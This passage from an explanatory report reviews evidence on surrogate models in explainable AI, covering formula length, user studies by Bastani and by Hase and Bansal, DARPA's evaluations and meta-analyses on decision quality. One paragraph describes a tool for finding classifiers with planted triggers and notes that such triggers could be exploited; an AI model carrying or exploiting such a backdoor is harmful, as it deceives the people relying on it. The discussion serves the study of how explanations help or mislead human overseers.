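GPT-6 Astra's surrogates were long, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's. The penalty formula from the start of this report gives a rough idea of whether the closer fit justifies the extra terms. If disagreement is one minus R-squared and each term adds a penalty of 0.001, the analyst's surrogate has a total of 0.041 + 0.042 = 0.083 and GPT-6 Astra's has 0.024 + 0.128 = 0.152, where lower is better. The longer formula is better only if the penalty per term is less than about 0.0002, so a reader would have to care very little about length to prefer it.

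Counting the terms overstates how hard the formula is to read. Of the 25 inputs, 21 are yes-or-no facts that need only one weight each, and a typical surrogate had about 25 products. The remaining 80 or so terms are for age, blood pressure, the delay before treatment and the number of deficits that doctors couldn't assess. The terms for each of these four inputs add up to a single curve, so a reader could look at four graphs, 21 weights and about 25 products instead of a formula with 128 terms.

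The products are the hardest part to interpret. If age appears in several of them, a reader has to combine all of those terms to see how another ten years would change one patient's risk. Liu and Yang describe these surrogates as something to test, and don't claim that a clinician could understand one at a glance. That seems right, because few people could keep the whole formula in mind, even though each part is readable.

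GPT-6 Astra also wrote a short explanation of each model in ordinary language, which is what most clinicians would read. The program evaluated only the structured part of each reply, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations were accurate or anyone found them helpful.

### Understanding the surrogate

MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes a review of explainable-AI papers that made claims about human users. The reviewers checked by hand whether people had evaluated the explanations and found that often they had not.

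Bastani and colleagues tested how well 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning understood extracted trees. For diabetes, the students answered questions about a tree with 31 nodes and about a shorter rule list. They did at least as well with the tree, and significantly better overall. On a question that required seeing which parts of the model mattered for patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list, whose rules have to be read in order. For cart-pole, the students did about as well with a tree of 15 nodes as with a decision set.

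This shows that people can read a small tree, but the questions were about the tree, not the forest, so a student could answer every one correctly even if the surrogate was wrong about the black box. Bastani and colleagues therefore also computed the correct answers for the black box. On the four diabetes questions they could check, the tree's answers all matched the black box's, and the rule list's matched on three. Both surrogates gave the right answers to all the cart-pole questions.

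One question was which patients a hospital should help to stop smoking if it wanted to reduce diabetes. For questions like this, Bastani and colleagues changed smokers' records to "non-smoker" and measured the average change in the forest's prediction. This is a sound way to learn how the forest uses smoking status, but it doesn't show what quitting would do for a patient. Adding nail fungus to patients' records could also lower their predicted risk, but that wouldn't show that the fungus prevents diabetes.

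### Predicting the black box

A stricter test is whether people can predict the black box's answers after seeing explanations of it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of this test. In the first, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its answers on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second, people predicted the model's answer to an altered version of an input they had already seen.

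Hase and Bansal ruled out easy ways to score well. In the test on new inputs, they didn't show people explanations of those inputs, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted score. They also balanced the inputs the model got right with those it got wrong. Otherwise, people could have predicted a good model's outputs well just by working out the true answers, since a good model is usually right.

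Thirty-two undergraduates gave more than 2,100 responses about two neural networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. The explanations came from LIME, Anchors, a method that changed an input step by step until the decision flipped ("decision boundary"), a model that classifies by similarity to known examples ("prototype"), and a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first two result columns group the responses by type of data, and the last two group the same responses by type of test.

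| | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if no explanation helped, so neither result is very secure. The prototype method is also a neural network that does its own classifying, not a surrogate fitted to another model. The only significant gain from a surrogate is therefore LIME's on the income data. Part of that gain could be due to practice, since everyone had already seen the examples once before they got the explanations.

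The study was small, so it doesn't show that the other explanations were useless. LIME's effect on film reviews was +1.0 points with a margin of error of 9.6, so the true effect could be a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour. These ratings didn't seem to predict how much an explanation helped with altered inputs. The combination was among the most highly rated but produced no clear improvement. This is a problem for evaluations that ask users whether they like a surrogate, because their approval can be badly misplaced. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, law students trusted a discriminatory model because its surrogate left out race.

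### DARPA's evaluations

DARPA planned from the start to test its explanations on people. According to Gunning and Aha, the teams were to compare a system that gave explanations with three alternatives: the same system without explanations, a version that gave partial explanations, and a standard system that couldn't explain itself. They were to measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system and task performance, and whether users trusted the system appropriately.

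Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides for a talk at the US National Academies, reported on experiments with about 12,700 people. Some 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people do worse.

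These conclusions are plausible, but they are limited evidence about model induction. Turek gives no effect sizes and doesn't separate the three strategies, and few of the funded teams fitted surrogates. The slide with the conclusions cites a May 2019 report on the programme's first phase. One of the conclusions is that people prefer explanations, but Hase and Bansal's ratings suggest that what people like is a poor guide to what helps them.

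Two of the more specific results came from methods other than surrogates. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare used Bayesian teaching to choose example images for radiologists looking at possible collapsed lungs. The radiologists could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition, which is good evidence that they had learned something about the algorithm. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding classifiers with planted triggers. People using it did better than the automated detectors of the time. They didn't need to recover the exact trigger, which makes the search easier than guessing a secret phrase but also means that other people could exploit the same trigger.

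One of DARPA's teams, at Charles River Analytics, reported that people form badly wrong ideas of how an AI system works, and that these ideas are hard to correct (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The team also concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation. A general-purpose surrogate tree is the same for every reader, so it would presumably do badly by that standard.

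### Whether explanations improve decisions

Most people who use an AI system care about predicting it only because they want to make better decisions. Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled experiments on classification tasks and found that people did better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations weren't the main reason for the improvement.

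A single study can overstate the benefit of explanations if it doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of seeing the AI's answer. Suppose people get 70% of cases right on their own, 79% when they see the AI's answer, and 80% when they also see an explanation. A study that compares only the first and last figures would report a ten-point gain from "explainable AI", although nine of those points came from the answer. Haag also found that the effect depended on the studies' risk of bias, and that the type of explanation hardly mattered. These results show no sign that surrogates help more than other explanations do.

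Gains and losses can also cancel out in an average. In an experiment by Cau and Spano (2025), local explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations made people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking rely on its answer less, and people who do enjoy it rely on the answer more. These results fit poorly with the DARPA finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. One possible reason is that people who enjoy effortful thinking can use an explanation to talk themselves into a wrong answer.
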